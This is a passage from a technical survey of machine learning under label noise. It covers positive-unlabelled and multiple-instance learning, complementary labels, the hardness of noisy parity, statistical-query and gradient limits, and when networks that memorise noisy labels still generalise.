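The correction fails if some positives are more likely to be recorded than others. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) finds this kind of bias in most positive-unlabelled data, for example because the recorded positives were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Suppose half of all positives are easy and have a 30% chance of being recorded, and the other half are hard and have a 2% chance. Most recorded positives are then easy ones, so the estimate of s is about 28% and the cut-off is 14%. The ideal classifier outputs 2% for the hard positives, so the learner calls them all negative and misses half of all positives. The data still distinguish hard positives from true negatives, which are never recorded.

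Choosing the rule that covers every recorded success with as few positives as possible avoids this mistake, because it doesn't use s. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) analysed this method in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* for the case where an exact rule is among the candidates. If the recorded successes are a random sample of the positives, the learner needs on the order of d/ε of them and as many unlabelled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the selection is biased, it needs 1/r times as many recorded successes, where r measures how under-represented the rarest kind of positive is in the record. In the example, hard cases make up half of all positives but only a sixteenth of the recorded ones, so r is 1/8 and the bound is eight times higher. This method can't learn a kind of positive that never succeeds, however much data there is.

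Mansouri and Ben-David also show that when no candidate rule is exact and the learner doesn't know what share of inputs is positive, the best general guarantee is a multiple of the lowest error any candidate achieves. If 10% of inputs are positive, the multiple is nine. The multiple has no effect when the true rule is among the candidates, because the lowest error is then zero.

### When one item decides the score of a group

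A learner can be certain that a success occurred without knowing what caused it. For example, a drug molecule can fold into several shapes and binds to its target if any one of them fits, but the experiment doesn't show which one did. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) uses this example to introduce multiple-instance learning, in which the learner sees labels for groups of items, called bags, but not for individual items. In the classical version, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive.

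This is one-sided noise in the opposite direction. If we pick one item from each bag and give it the bag's label, a positive item always gets the right label, but a negative item gets the wrong one whenever another item in its bag is positive. With ten independent items per bag, each with a 10% chance of being positive, a negative item is mislabelled with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai showing that any family of rules efficiently learnable with one-sided random noise is also efficiently learnable from bags of independent items.

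Independence is a strong assumption, since the shapes of one molecule are related. Sabato and Tishby dropped it and found that the number of bags needed to classify new bags grows only logarithmically with bag size. Classifying individual items may still be impossible. For example, if every bag contains one positive and one negative item, every bag is positive, and the labels can't be used to tell which item is which.

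Even when the data identify the rule, gradient descent may not find it. Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, studied a simple model in which each bag contains n items and each item is a random list of d numbers. A hidden direction gives every item a score, and the bag's label is the highest score in it. Some bags also contain a planted item that points in the hidden direction. Taking a maximum makes gradients vanish, so the learner uses a weighted average that favours high-scoring items. It learns both the direction and how strongly to favour those items (the sharpness).

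Levien and GrandPre let n and d grow together, with a = (ln n)/d held fixed, and found two abrupt transitions:

- **Retrieval.** If the learned direction is close enough to the hidden one, nearly all of the weight in a positive bag goes to the planted item. Otherwise almost none does, the gradient for the direction vanishes, and training adjusts only the scale and the sharpness.
- **Freezing.** Once the sharpness passes √(2a), the highest-scoring ordinary item dominates any bag in which the planted item doesn't. Increasing the sharpness further changes nothing, so its gradient vanishes too.

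The starting direction therefore matters a lot. With the settings in their simulations, the formulas require an initial overlap of about 0.29, where 1 means perfect alignment. A random direction in 150 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.08. With three items per bag and 22 dimensions, runs that started above the threshold behaved differently from those that started below it. The loss levelled off for every starting direction with 1,808 items and 150 dimensions.

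In both cases, according to the theory, the planted items were prominent enough for the labels to identify the hidden direction, so the failure came from the training method. Levien and GrandPre suggest combining gradient descent with methods that alternate between guessing the deciding item and refitting the direction. Their model is much simpler than a practical network.

### What a wrong answer rules out

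Failures can also be informative. A label that is always wrong rules out one class for certain. With ten equally common classes and errors spread evenly, such a label carries ln(10/9), or 0.105 nats, of mutual information, while a label that is right 20% of the time carries only 0.044 nats. Matching one clean label takes about 22 of the always-wrong labels, or 52 of the labels that are right 20% of the time.

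A complementary label names a class the input does not belong to. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning (2026)* covers labels that exclude several classes at once. With ten classes, a label that excludes five at random carries ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information, and one that excludes nine identifies the right answer.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested what ordinary training does with such labels in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with a chosen share of the labels replaced by random wrong digits. In a separate condition, they drew every label at random from all ten digits, so about 90% were wrong. They repeated each condition ten times. The table combines their accuracies with the information in each label.

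| Wrong labels | Nats per label | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.363 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.751 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.311 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.044 | 86.3% | 20.0% |
| About 90% (all random) | 0 | not reported | 10.1% |
| 100% | 0.105 | not reported | 0.5% |

When every training label was wrong, the network got only 0.5% of new digits right, far below the chance level of 10%. To score that low, it must have recognised the digits well enough to avoid the right answer. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated that a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities carried about 0.092 nats of information about the true digit, close to the 0.105 nats in a training label. With entirely random labels, the figure was about 0.005 nats. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, where accuracy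 was 1.6% when every label was wrong.

This measure understates how much a network could learn. Even for an ideal network, a random draw would reveal just 0.105 nats, although the digit with the lowest probability would always be the right one. Baygorrea and Gomes warn that researchers who replace every label with a wrong one to create pure noise may be giving the network a learnable task.

If the labels are known to be complementary, meaning that each names a wrong class, the loss can be changed instead of choosing the class with the lowest score. If the network gives class j a probability p_j, and wrong labels are spread evenly across the K classes, the probability that the recorded label is j should be (1−p_j)/(K−1). Training on the negative logarithm of this probability lowers the network's probability for the excluded class, and the right class then gets the highest score.

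Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, tested a method of this kind, called forward correction, giving each image one label drawn evenly from the wrong classes. It reached 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 5.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 4.0% on TinyImageNet-200, which has two hundred. The information formula helps explain the drop. CIFAR-10's 50,000 complementary labels carry about as much information as 2,300 clean ones, while the same number on CIFAR-100 carry only as much as about 110 clean ones, or roughly one per class.

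Mai and colleagues raised these accuracies to 81.2%, 46.7% and 32.2% by making the wrong labels less random. They sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and drew four candidate classes for each cluster. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then picked for each image a candidate that did not match it. Each class tends to get its own small set of wrong labels this way, so a wrong label gives some information about the right one. If every class in CIFAR-100 had its own four possible wrong labels, used equally often, a label could carry up to ln(100/4), or 3.2 nats, instead of 0.01.

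On CIFAR-100, this even beat the 36.5% accuracy from asking the same vision-language model for the right class and training on its answers. But some of the accuracy came from sources other than the wrong labels. The clusters showed which images were alike, and the learner used five correctly labelled images per class to work out which wrong labels went with which classes. On CIFAR-100 that is 500 clean labels, more than four times what all the evenly spread complementary labels were worth.

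Complementary labels also lose most of their information if even a few of them name the true class. *CAVA (2026)* points out that training on such a label pushes the network away from the correct answer. With ten classes, the information per label falls from 0.105 to 0.017 nats when 5% of the labels name the true class, and to zero at 10%.

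## Rules that noise makes infeasible to learn

A learner can have enough noisy examples to identify a rule and still have no practical way to find it. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets. The hidden one is easy to find when every label is right, but nobody knows a fast method that works when a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

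### Solving a parity by hand

Suppose there are four bits and the hidden subset consists of the first and the third. Four well-chosen examples are enough to find it.

| Example | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 |
| C | 0011 | 1 |
| D | 0001 | 0 |

In D only the fourth bit is on and the label is 0, so the fourth bit is not in the subset. Adding two examples bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0 (an operation called XOR), gives another valid example, whose label is the sum of the two labels added the same way. C plus D is 0010 with label 1, so the third bit is in the subset. B, C and D add up to 0100 with label 0, so the second bit is not in it. All four add up to 1000 with label 1, so the first bit is in it. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. For n bits it takes slightly more than n random examples and about n³ steps.

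If noise flips the label of D to 1, all four conclusions reverse because each depends on D. The method then returns the second and fourth bits instead of the first and third.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the general formula. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

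½ + ½(1−2η)^s.

Each extra label multiplies the signal by 1−2η, because the new sum is right only if the old sum and the new label are both right or both wrong. With 10% noise, the method above gets the fourth bit right 90% of the time, the third 82%, the second 76% and the first 70%. With 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 labels to decide each bit, so the result is right only 50.0007% of the time.

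With enough examples, the data still determine the subset. Identifying one of 2ⁿ subsets takes n bits of information, and a label flipped with probability η carries at most 1−H(η) bits, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1−η) log₂(1−η) is the binary entropy. A learner therefore needs at least n/(1−H(η)) examples, and for large n only slightly more are enough. For n = 100, this is about 190 examples at 10% noise and 3,400 at 40%. A learner could find the subset by counting how many labels each candidate gets wrong, but there are far too many candidates to check.

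At 100 bits and 10% noise, a computer can find the rule more easily by drawing batches of 100 labels, solving each batch for a rule and testing that rule on other examples. About one batch in 38,000 has entirely correct labels. This method becomes infeasible with more noise or more bits. At 100 bits and 40% noise, only about one batch in 10²² is correct, and at 1,000 bits and 10% noise, only about one in 10⁴⁶ is.

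### Shorter sums from more data

Elimination needs few examples but adds many labels together. Blum and colleagues found a way to add far fewer labels by starting with far more examples:

1. Divide the n bits into a blocks of b bits each.
2. Group the examples that have the same last block. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others and then discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now all zeros. There are 2^b possible blocks, so this step uses up at most 2^b examples.
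3. Do the same for the next block to the left, and continue until only the first block is left. Each remaining example is now the sum of 2^(a−1) original ones.
4. Look for the input 1000…0, whose label is evidence about whether the first bit is in the subset. Repeat with new examples, take a majority vote, and then do the same for every other bit.

With 100 bits split into four blocks of 25, each run starts with about 134 million examples and sums only eight labels at a time. At 10% noise, a sum of eight labels is right 58% of the time, so a majority vote over several hundred sums is enough to determine each bit. At 40% noise, a sum is right only 50.0001% of the time. Using two blocks of 50 would raise this to 52%, but each run would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples.

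Blum and colleagues balance the trade-off between a and b by setting a = ½ log₂ n and b = 2n/log₂ n. For any constant noise rate below one half, the running time and the number of examples are then both 2^O(n/log n), where the O hides a constant factor. This is only slightly better than 2ⁿ. But if the learner knows that only the first log n × log log n bits can matter, the method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

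Much shorter sums exist, but finding them is hard. Blum and colleagues point out that a fast way to find nearly the smallest set of examples that adds up to a given input would reduce the running time to 2^O(√n).

### The best known running times

The fastest known algorithm for learning parities over n bits with a constant noise rate runs in 2^O(n/log n) time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes this as the state of the art, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same figure. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists, but nobody has proved it.

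Cryptographers rely on this difficulty. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call it a foundational assumption, used in both secret-key and public-key encryption. Shiu (2026), in *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, explored a quantum attack on the kind of problem that protects Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack was meant to generate more noisy examples, which might then let an attacker eliminate the bits one at a time. It was unlikely to reveal the subset directly.

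*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method for a related problem, deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be true. An internal Claude model found the method in October 2026, and it was checked in the proof language Lean. The method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture. But the obvious way to write a noisy parity problem on n bits as such a formula takes about n² variables, so the result does not lead directly to a faster method for parity.

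AI also contributed to a result on a sparse version of noisy parity, in which each input has only k ones among its n bits. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies how to tell noisy parity labels from coin flips. The method is to find a set of inputs that add up to all zeros. If the labels follow a parity, the correct labels of that set also add up to 0, so the noisy ones usually do too if the set is small enough. If the labels are coin flips, they add up to 0 only half the time.

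Bangachev's improvement is a faster way to find such sets when the noise is low:

- Set aside a small group of bit positions, and keep only the inputs with exactly two ones outside it.
- Treat each of these inputs as a line joining two points in a network, and look for short loops. Adding up the inputs around a loop cancels everything outside the group.
- Use ordinary elimination to cancel what remains inside the group.

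Ignoring constant factors, the previous method of this kind needs about ten million examples for 10,000-bit inputs with four ones each and 0.1% noise. The new method needs about a million, and 20,000 would be enough with unlimited computation. Bangachev used AI to find the new method's connection to a 2009 algorithm by Alon and Feige, which handled inputs with three ones. Recovering the hidden subset can take up to n times as many examples as detecting that one exists.

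*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) gives a recovery method for sparse inputs with high noise. The method runs in time n^(D+O(1)), and the choice of D sets the trade-off between running time, noise and the number of examples.

### Learning from averages

Most learning methods tolerate random noise much better than elimination does, because they depend on averages over many examples. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) formalizes this idea with the statistical query. The learner chooses a yes-or-no property of a labelled example, such as "the first bit is 1 and the label is 1", and a tolerance τ. It receives the proportion of correctly labelled examples that have the property, accurate to within τ, and never sees an individual example. An efficient learner may ask only polynomially many queries, and τ may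 not be too small.

A learner with only noisy examples can still work out the answers. For some inputs the label affects whether the example has the property, and for the rest it makes no difference. Let p₁ be the share of inputs for which the label matters. Let P be the true proportion of examples with the property, and let Q be the part of P that comes from inputs for which the label makes no difference. Flipping a label reverses the answer for the first kind of input and leaves it alone for the second, so the proportion in the noisy data is

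P′ = (1−2η)P + ηp₁ + 2ηQ.

Solving for P gives

P = (P′ − ηp₁ − 2ηQ) / (1−2η).

The learner can measure P′ directly, and p₁ and Q do not depend on the labels. In the example, the label matters only when the first bit is 1. If the first bit is 1 in half of all inputs, then p₁ = 0.5 and Q = 0. With 40% noise, a noisy proportion of 26% corresponds to a true proportion of (0.26 − 0.2)/0.2, or 30%.

Dividing by 1−2η also magnifies measurement errors, so the number of examples needed again grows as 1/(1−2η)². If the noise rate is unknown, the learner can try closely spaced values and keep the rule that best matches the noisy labels. Kearns also extended the result to noise that comes in bursts, as long as it doesn't depend on the inputs and its average rate stays below one half. Shuffling the examples makes the bursts look like ordinary random noise.

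Kearns found that practically every family of rules then known to be efficiently learnable from clean data was also learnable from statistical queries, and therefore from noisy data. Parity was a notable exception. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so knowing that a guess is wrong reveals almost nothing about which subset of bits defines the correct one. Kearns proved that when the n input bits are uniformly random, the true answer to any query has variance at most 1/2^(n+2) across all possible hidden subsets.

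For 100 bits, the standard deviation is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. With a tolerance of 0.001, the same reply is acceptable for all but a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ of the subsets, so a query almost never rules out more than that. This limit does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation, and it applies even when all the labels are right. Elimination avoids it by using individual examples.

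The method of Blum and colleagues also works with individual examples, so it can learn some noisy parities that cannot be learned from statistical queries. They proved that allowing queries about groups of up to about log n examples does not expand the set of rules a learner can predict at least slightly better than by guessing.

### What a gradient reveals about a parity

Gradient descent also relies on averages. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one weight is the average of (p − y)g, where p is the probability the network gives to label 1, y is the actual label, and g measures how much the weight affects the network's score. Only the average of yg depends on the hidden subset.

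That dependence is small. If each parity is written as a function that equals +1 or −1, the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to the average of g². If the hidden subset is random, the expected square of its parity's correlation with g is therefore 1/2ⁿ of that average. For 100 bits, the part of the gradient that identifies the right subset is typically about 10⁻¹⁵ of the size of g. Label noise shrinks it further, by a factor of 1−2η.

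Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers with a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is enough to hide such a signal. Random sampling also hides it, because the average over a batch of B examples fluctuates by about 1/√B. The batch would need on the order of 2ⁿ examples for the signal to stand out. That is about a million examples for 20 bits, which is practical, but about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

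*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) turns this kind of argument into proofs of failure. It measures how well one randomly chosen rule predicts another by squaring their average agreement (with answers written as ±1) and averaging the result over pairs of rules. This "cross-predictability" is 2⁻ⁿ for parities over random subsets of n bits. The paper proves that polynomial-size networks fail to learn such rules in a polynomial number of steps if random noise, even exponentially small, disturbs the gradient, or if each example can change only a limited amount of what the network stores. Gaussian elimination would still work if the same amount of noise were added to the labels.

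These conditions matter because Abbe and Sandon also show that exact stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from a carefully designed starting point, which makes the network emulate another algorithm. A step based on one example at full precision can store that whole example in the weights, while a step based on a large batch keeps only an average over the examples. They argue that training from ordinary random starting weights fails even without added noise or memory limits.

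One experiment used pictures of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units trained on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures for up to 80 passes. It fitted the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed only slightly more than 169 examples, so 1,000 were enough to determine the rule. The experiment covered only one small network and one small dataset, and the evidence that more training would not help comes from the proofs.

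Abbe and Sandon don't expect typical image or sound tasks to behave this way. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to pick up some of that last signal, and training can build on it. Networks also learn some arithmetic rules from noisy labels, such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

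### Parities that networks can learn

Parity becomes manageable when the hidden subset is small. If the subset has k of the n bits, there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) candidates, and a learner can check them all. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* treats this search as the simple baseline. The table shows what the search requires for 100 bits with 40% noise. The numbers of examples come from the sharper formula for counting disagreements, with a 5% chance of failure and the fact that any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs.

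| Bits in the hidden subset | Candidate subsets | Examples that are enough | Labels to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,500 | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | 75 million | 2,100 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 3,300 | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Any number | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7,200 | 9.2 × 10³³ |

A laptop can learn a rule with three hidden bits in seconds. Going from three bits to ten roughly doubles the number of examples needed but multiplies the computation by more than 200 million.

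Abbe and Sandon prove that, under their noise or memory conditions, gradient descent also fails to learn parities of k out of n bits when k grows with n, however slowly. They note that a network can learn parities of a fixed size k if its first layer computes the parity of every possible set of k bits, because training then only has to find the one that matches the labels. With 100 bits, that layer needs 161,700 units for k = 3 and 17 trillion for k = 10.

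Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) found that two-layer networks they designed for noisy parity outperformed classical algorithms when the noise was high and the number of bits was low. One test case had 26 bits and labels that were wrong 49.8% of the time. By the entropy formula, even an ideal learner would need about 2.3 million labels. A classical method that guesses which labels are correct and then uses elimination had taken 3.12 days on 64 processor cores. With 26 bits there are only 67 million possible subsets, so success at this size doesn't conflict with the limits on long parities.

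### More examples in exchange for speed

Noise can also create a gap between what is possible and what is practical without making a rule infeasible to learn. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies half-spaces, which are rules with a flat boundary. It scales every input to length 1 and assumes that none lies closer to the boundary than a distance γ, called the margin.

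With clean labels, about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough to reach an error of ε, and the perceptron, a simple algorithm from 1958, reaches it quickly with that many. With a fixed rate of random noise, ε is the excess error on noisy labels, as in Massart and Nédélec's bounds. The same order of examples is still enough in principle, apart from logarithmic factors, but every known polynomial-time method needs a number that grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

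Diakonikolas and colleagues give a method that needs about 1/(γ²ε²). It keeps a list of weights w and, for each input x with a label y of +1 or −1, computes

½[(1−2η) sign(w·x) − y] x.

It averages this over the data, moves w a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. If w points in the true direction, the average label for x is (1−2η) sign(w·x), so random errors cancel and the average update is zero.

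Ignoring constants and logarithms, this method needs about a million examples for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, although about 10,000 would be enough with unlimited computation. Halving ε quadruples the number this method needs but only doubles the number needed with unlimited computation.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, at a noise rate of one third, an efficient method based on statistical queries needs at least about 1/(√γ ε²) examples. For the same γ and ε, that is about 32,000. The proof shows that the number of examples these methods need must grow as 1/ε², but it leaves open how that number depends on the margin. The bound also applies to tests based on low-degree polynomials, but not to every algorithm. Blum and colleagues' method for parity shows that working with individual examples can sometimes beat a limit on statistical queries.

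## Why a network that can memorise noise may still generalise

Gradient descent fails on long parities because it can't find the rule. On more ordinary tasks, the danger is that a network memorises wrong labels as well as learning the rule. Many networks have enough weights to store every wrong label in their training data, but they often do well on new inputs anyway, which classical theory gives no reason to expect.

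### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard image networks on the result. One of them, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels. It got 9.78% of new images right, which is no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted every label but got 85.75% of new images right. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted its training settings for the task.

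Memorising on this scale doesn't require such a large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n different inputs, each made of d numbers. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights.

These results undermine a common way of guaranteeing generalisation, which is to limit what a learner can represent. One measure of this capacity is Rademacher complexity, R. For two classes, written as +1 and −1, we label the n training inputs by coin flips and find the rule that agrees with the flips best. R is the average, over many sets of flips, of that rule's share of matches minus its share of mismatches. A standard bound then holds with high probability for every rule the learner might choose:

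error on new inputs ≤ error on the training data + R + a small term that shrinks as n grows.

Rademacher complexity, R, measures how well a set of rules can fit random labels. With a million possible rules and 50,000 training examples, R is at most 0.024, so a rule that does well on the training data is very likely to do well on new inputs too. If a network can fit any labels, R is 1, and the bound guarantees only that its error on new inputs is at most 100%, which is true of any network.

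A better measure of capacity would not solve this problem. A bound that depends only on the network and the inputs must also hold for random labels, where the error with ten classes is 90%, so it can't guarantee less than 90% error for the true labels. Standard techniques to discourage memorising don't explain the difference, because Inception scored 85.75% without two of the most common ones and 89.05% with them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the idea that training implicitly confines a network to simple rules. If it did, the network would have high training error on random labels.

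Any explanation therefore has to involve the labels and how the network fits them. The two main possibilities are that the network learns the rule before it memorises the errors, and that it memorises the errors in a way that hardly affects its predictions on new inputs.

### Shared patterns come first

Suppose ten similar photographs show cats, but two are labelled "dog". We write "cat" as +1 and "dog" as −1, and start with a network that outputs 0 for all ten. Because the photographs are alike, a training step that changes the output for one changes the output for each of the others by 99% as much.

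Each label is the sum of a shared part, which is the average label of +0.6, and an individual part, which is the label's difference from that average. The individual part is +0.4 for the eight right labels and −1.6 for the two wrong ones. All ten photographs pull the network in the same direction on the shared part, with a combined strength of 1 + 9 × 0.99, or 9.91. Their pulls almost cancel on the individual part, which leaves a strength of 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. With a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, each step closes 99.1% of the remaining shared gap but only 0.1% of the remaining individual gap.

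| Training steps | Output for photographs labelled "cat" | Output for photographs labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.584 |
| 100 | 0.638 | 0.448 |
| 470 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | −0.989 |

Until about step 470, the network classifies all ten photographs as cats and so corrects the two wrong labels. After that it starts to reproduce them. Stopping training before this point is called early stopping. With more noise, training has to stop sooner. With four wrong labels out of ten, the average is only +0.2 and the network starts to reproduce the errors at about step 180.

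Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The inputs form tight clusters, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same true class.
- Each class is a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least Δ apart.
- The hidden layer is wide enough. The width depends on the number of clusters and how distinct they are, but not on the number of examples.
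- At most a fraction Δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. It doesn't matter which ones.

After a certain number of training steps, the network will, with high probability, give the right class for every input near a cluster centre, including the training inputs with wrong labels.

With two classes at −1 and +1, Δ is 2 and the theorem allows 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, Δ is 2/9 and it allows only 2.8%. The limit is this strict largely because the classes are placed on a line. A squared loss draws the output for each cluster towards the cluster's average label. If a fraction ρ of the labels move from one end of the line to the other, the average moves by 2ρ, and the network picks the wrong class once this exceeds Δ/2. In this set-up, no proof could raise the limit above Δ/4, which is 50% for two classes and 5.6% for ten. A network with a separate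 score for each class doesn't have this problem when the noise is symmetric.

Memorising noise also requires larger changes to the weights. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak showed that the minimum distance the weights must move from their starting point to give two inputs different labels is inversely proportional to the distance between the inputs. If a wrongly labelled image is half as far from its correctly labelled neighbour, the weights must move at least twice as far.

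Real networks seem to have the fast and slow directions that the theory needs. Using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, the researchers measured how strongly small weight changes could move the network's outputs in different directions. Only 10 to 20 directions were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest one.

Choosing when to stop training doesn't require clean labels. Under symmetric noise, accuracy on held-out noisy labels is λ times the clean accuracy plus (1−λ)/K, so on average both peak at the same point. But at λ = 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in clean accuracy raises the noisy accuracy by only one point.

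The argument assumes that similar inputs usually have the same answer. Under exact arithmetic rules they often don't, and a network can fit the wrong labels before it learns the rule.

### When the network fits every label

If training continues until the network has fitted every wrong label, the result depends on how far each error spreads to new inputs. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted learning methods by their error as the amount of data grows without limit. For a deterministic rule, symmetric noise and a score against clean labels, their three categories are:

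- **Benign overfitting:** the error falls to zero.
- **Tempered overfitting:** the error settles somewhere between zero and the error of random guessing.
- **Catastrophic overfitting:** the network does no better than guessing. If the task is to predict a number, the error grows without limit.

Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is tempered. With enough data, that example almost always has the same true class as the new one, so the method is wrong whenever the copied label is wrong, and its error rate equals the share of wrong labels. If the method instead takes a vote among several neighbours, and their number grows slowly with the amount of data, the error falls to zero, but the method no longer fits every training label.

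Kernel regression can fall into any of the three categories. It predicts a number for a new input by combining the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. Very wide networks behave in much the same way. The similarity measure, or kernel, gives each pattern a strength that determines how easily the method fits it, and the category depends on how quickly strength declines from one pattern to the next. Mallinar and colleagues found that if the i-th pattern has strength i^(−a), with a above 1, and the noise has variance σ², the squared error on noisy data tends to aσ². This is tempered, because the lowest possible error is σ². A slightly slower decline, just faster than 1/i, is benign, and a decline faster than any power of i is catastrophic. The commonly used Laplace kernel has a = (d+1)/d for inputs with d dimensions, so with ten dimensions the error tends to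 a value only 10% above the lowest possible. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

The networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained to fit every label showed tempered overfitting. On two-class image tasks, their clean error settled close to the noise rate, while networks whose training was stopped early approached zero error as the training set grew. Even when the right answer was the same for every input, a network that fitted every noisy label made mistakes on new inputs. Baygorrea and Gomes's ten-class MNIST networks also came close to this pattern, with final accuracy near the share of training labels that were correct.

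### Why a larger model can suffer less from noise

Least-squares regression is a simple case in which noise severely harms a medium-sized model but barely affects a large one. For 100 examples with independent, normally distributed features, a standard formula gives the error that noise adds on new inputs, as a multiple of the noise variance.

| Features | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
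| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 features, exactly one set of weights fits all 100 labels, and those weights may have to be huge. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. As a model grows, its error on new inputs can therefore fall, climb to a peak near the point where it can just fit the data, and then fall again. This is called double descent. Mallinar and colleagues classify the peak as catastrophic. The table excludes error from failing to learn the true pattern, which can also change with the number of features.

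Overfitting can become benign when there are far more features than examples. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies two classes separated by a flat boundary. Each input is random noise with a fixed signal added for one class and subtracted for the other.

A simplified version shows how such a classifier can memorise every wrong label without harming its predictions on new examples. Suppose it has 1,000 training examples, each with ten million features. The signal has a squared length of 2,500, the noise has variance 1 in every feature, and 40% of the labels are wrong. The classifier flips the sign of every feature in the examples labelled negative, then adds all 1,000 examples together. To score an input, it multiplies the input by this sum, feature by feature, and adds up the results.

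For a new input, the 600 right labels outnumber the 400 wrong ones by 200, so the signal contributes 200 × 2,500, or 500,000, in favour of the right class. The random parts of the examples add a fluctuation of only about √(1,000 × 10,000,000), or 100,000, so the classifier almost always chooses the right class. For a training example, the sum also includes that example's own random part, which contributes about 10,000,000 in favour of its recorded label. The classifier therefore fits every wrong label, but this doesn't affect new inputs because they don't share those random parts.

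At 49% noise, the surplus of correct labels averages only 20, with chance fluctuations of about 32, so the sum may point the wrong way. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that overfitting can be benign at any fixed noise rate η below one half, but their bound on the extra error grows as 1/(1−2η)². The signal must also be much stronger than the fourth root of the number of features divided by the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves a similar result for boundaries that don't pass through the origin, under conditions that also tighten as the noise rate approaches one half.

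A stronger signal keeps lowering the error bound if there is no label noise, but with label noise the bound only falls to a certain level. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) traces a similar effect to a part of the solution that comes from the wrong labels. This part doesn't depend on the signal, and it starts to dominate as the signal grows.

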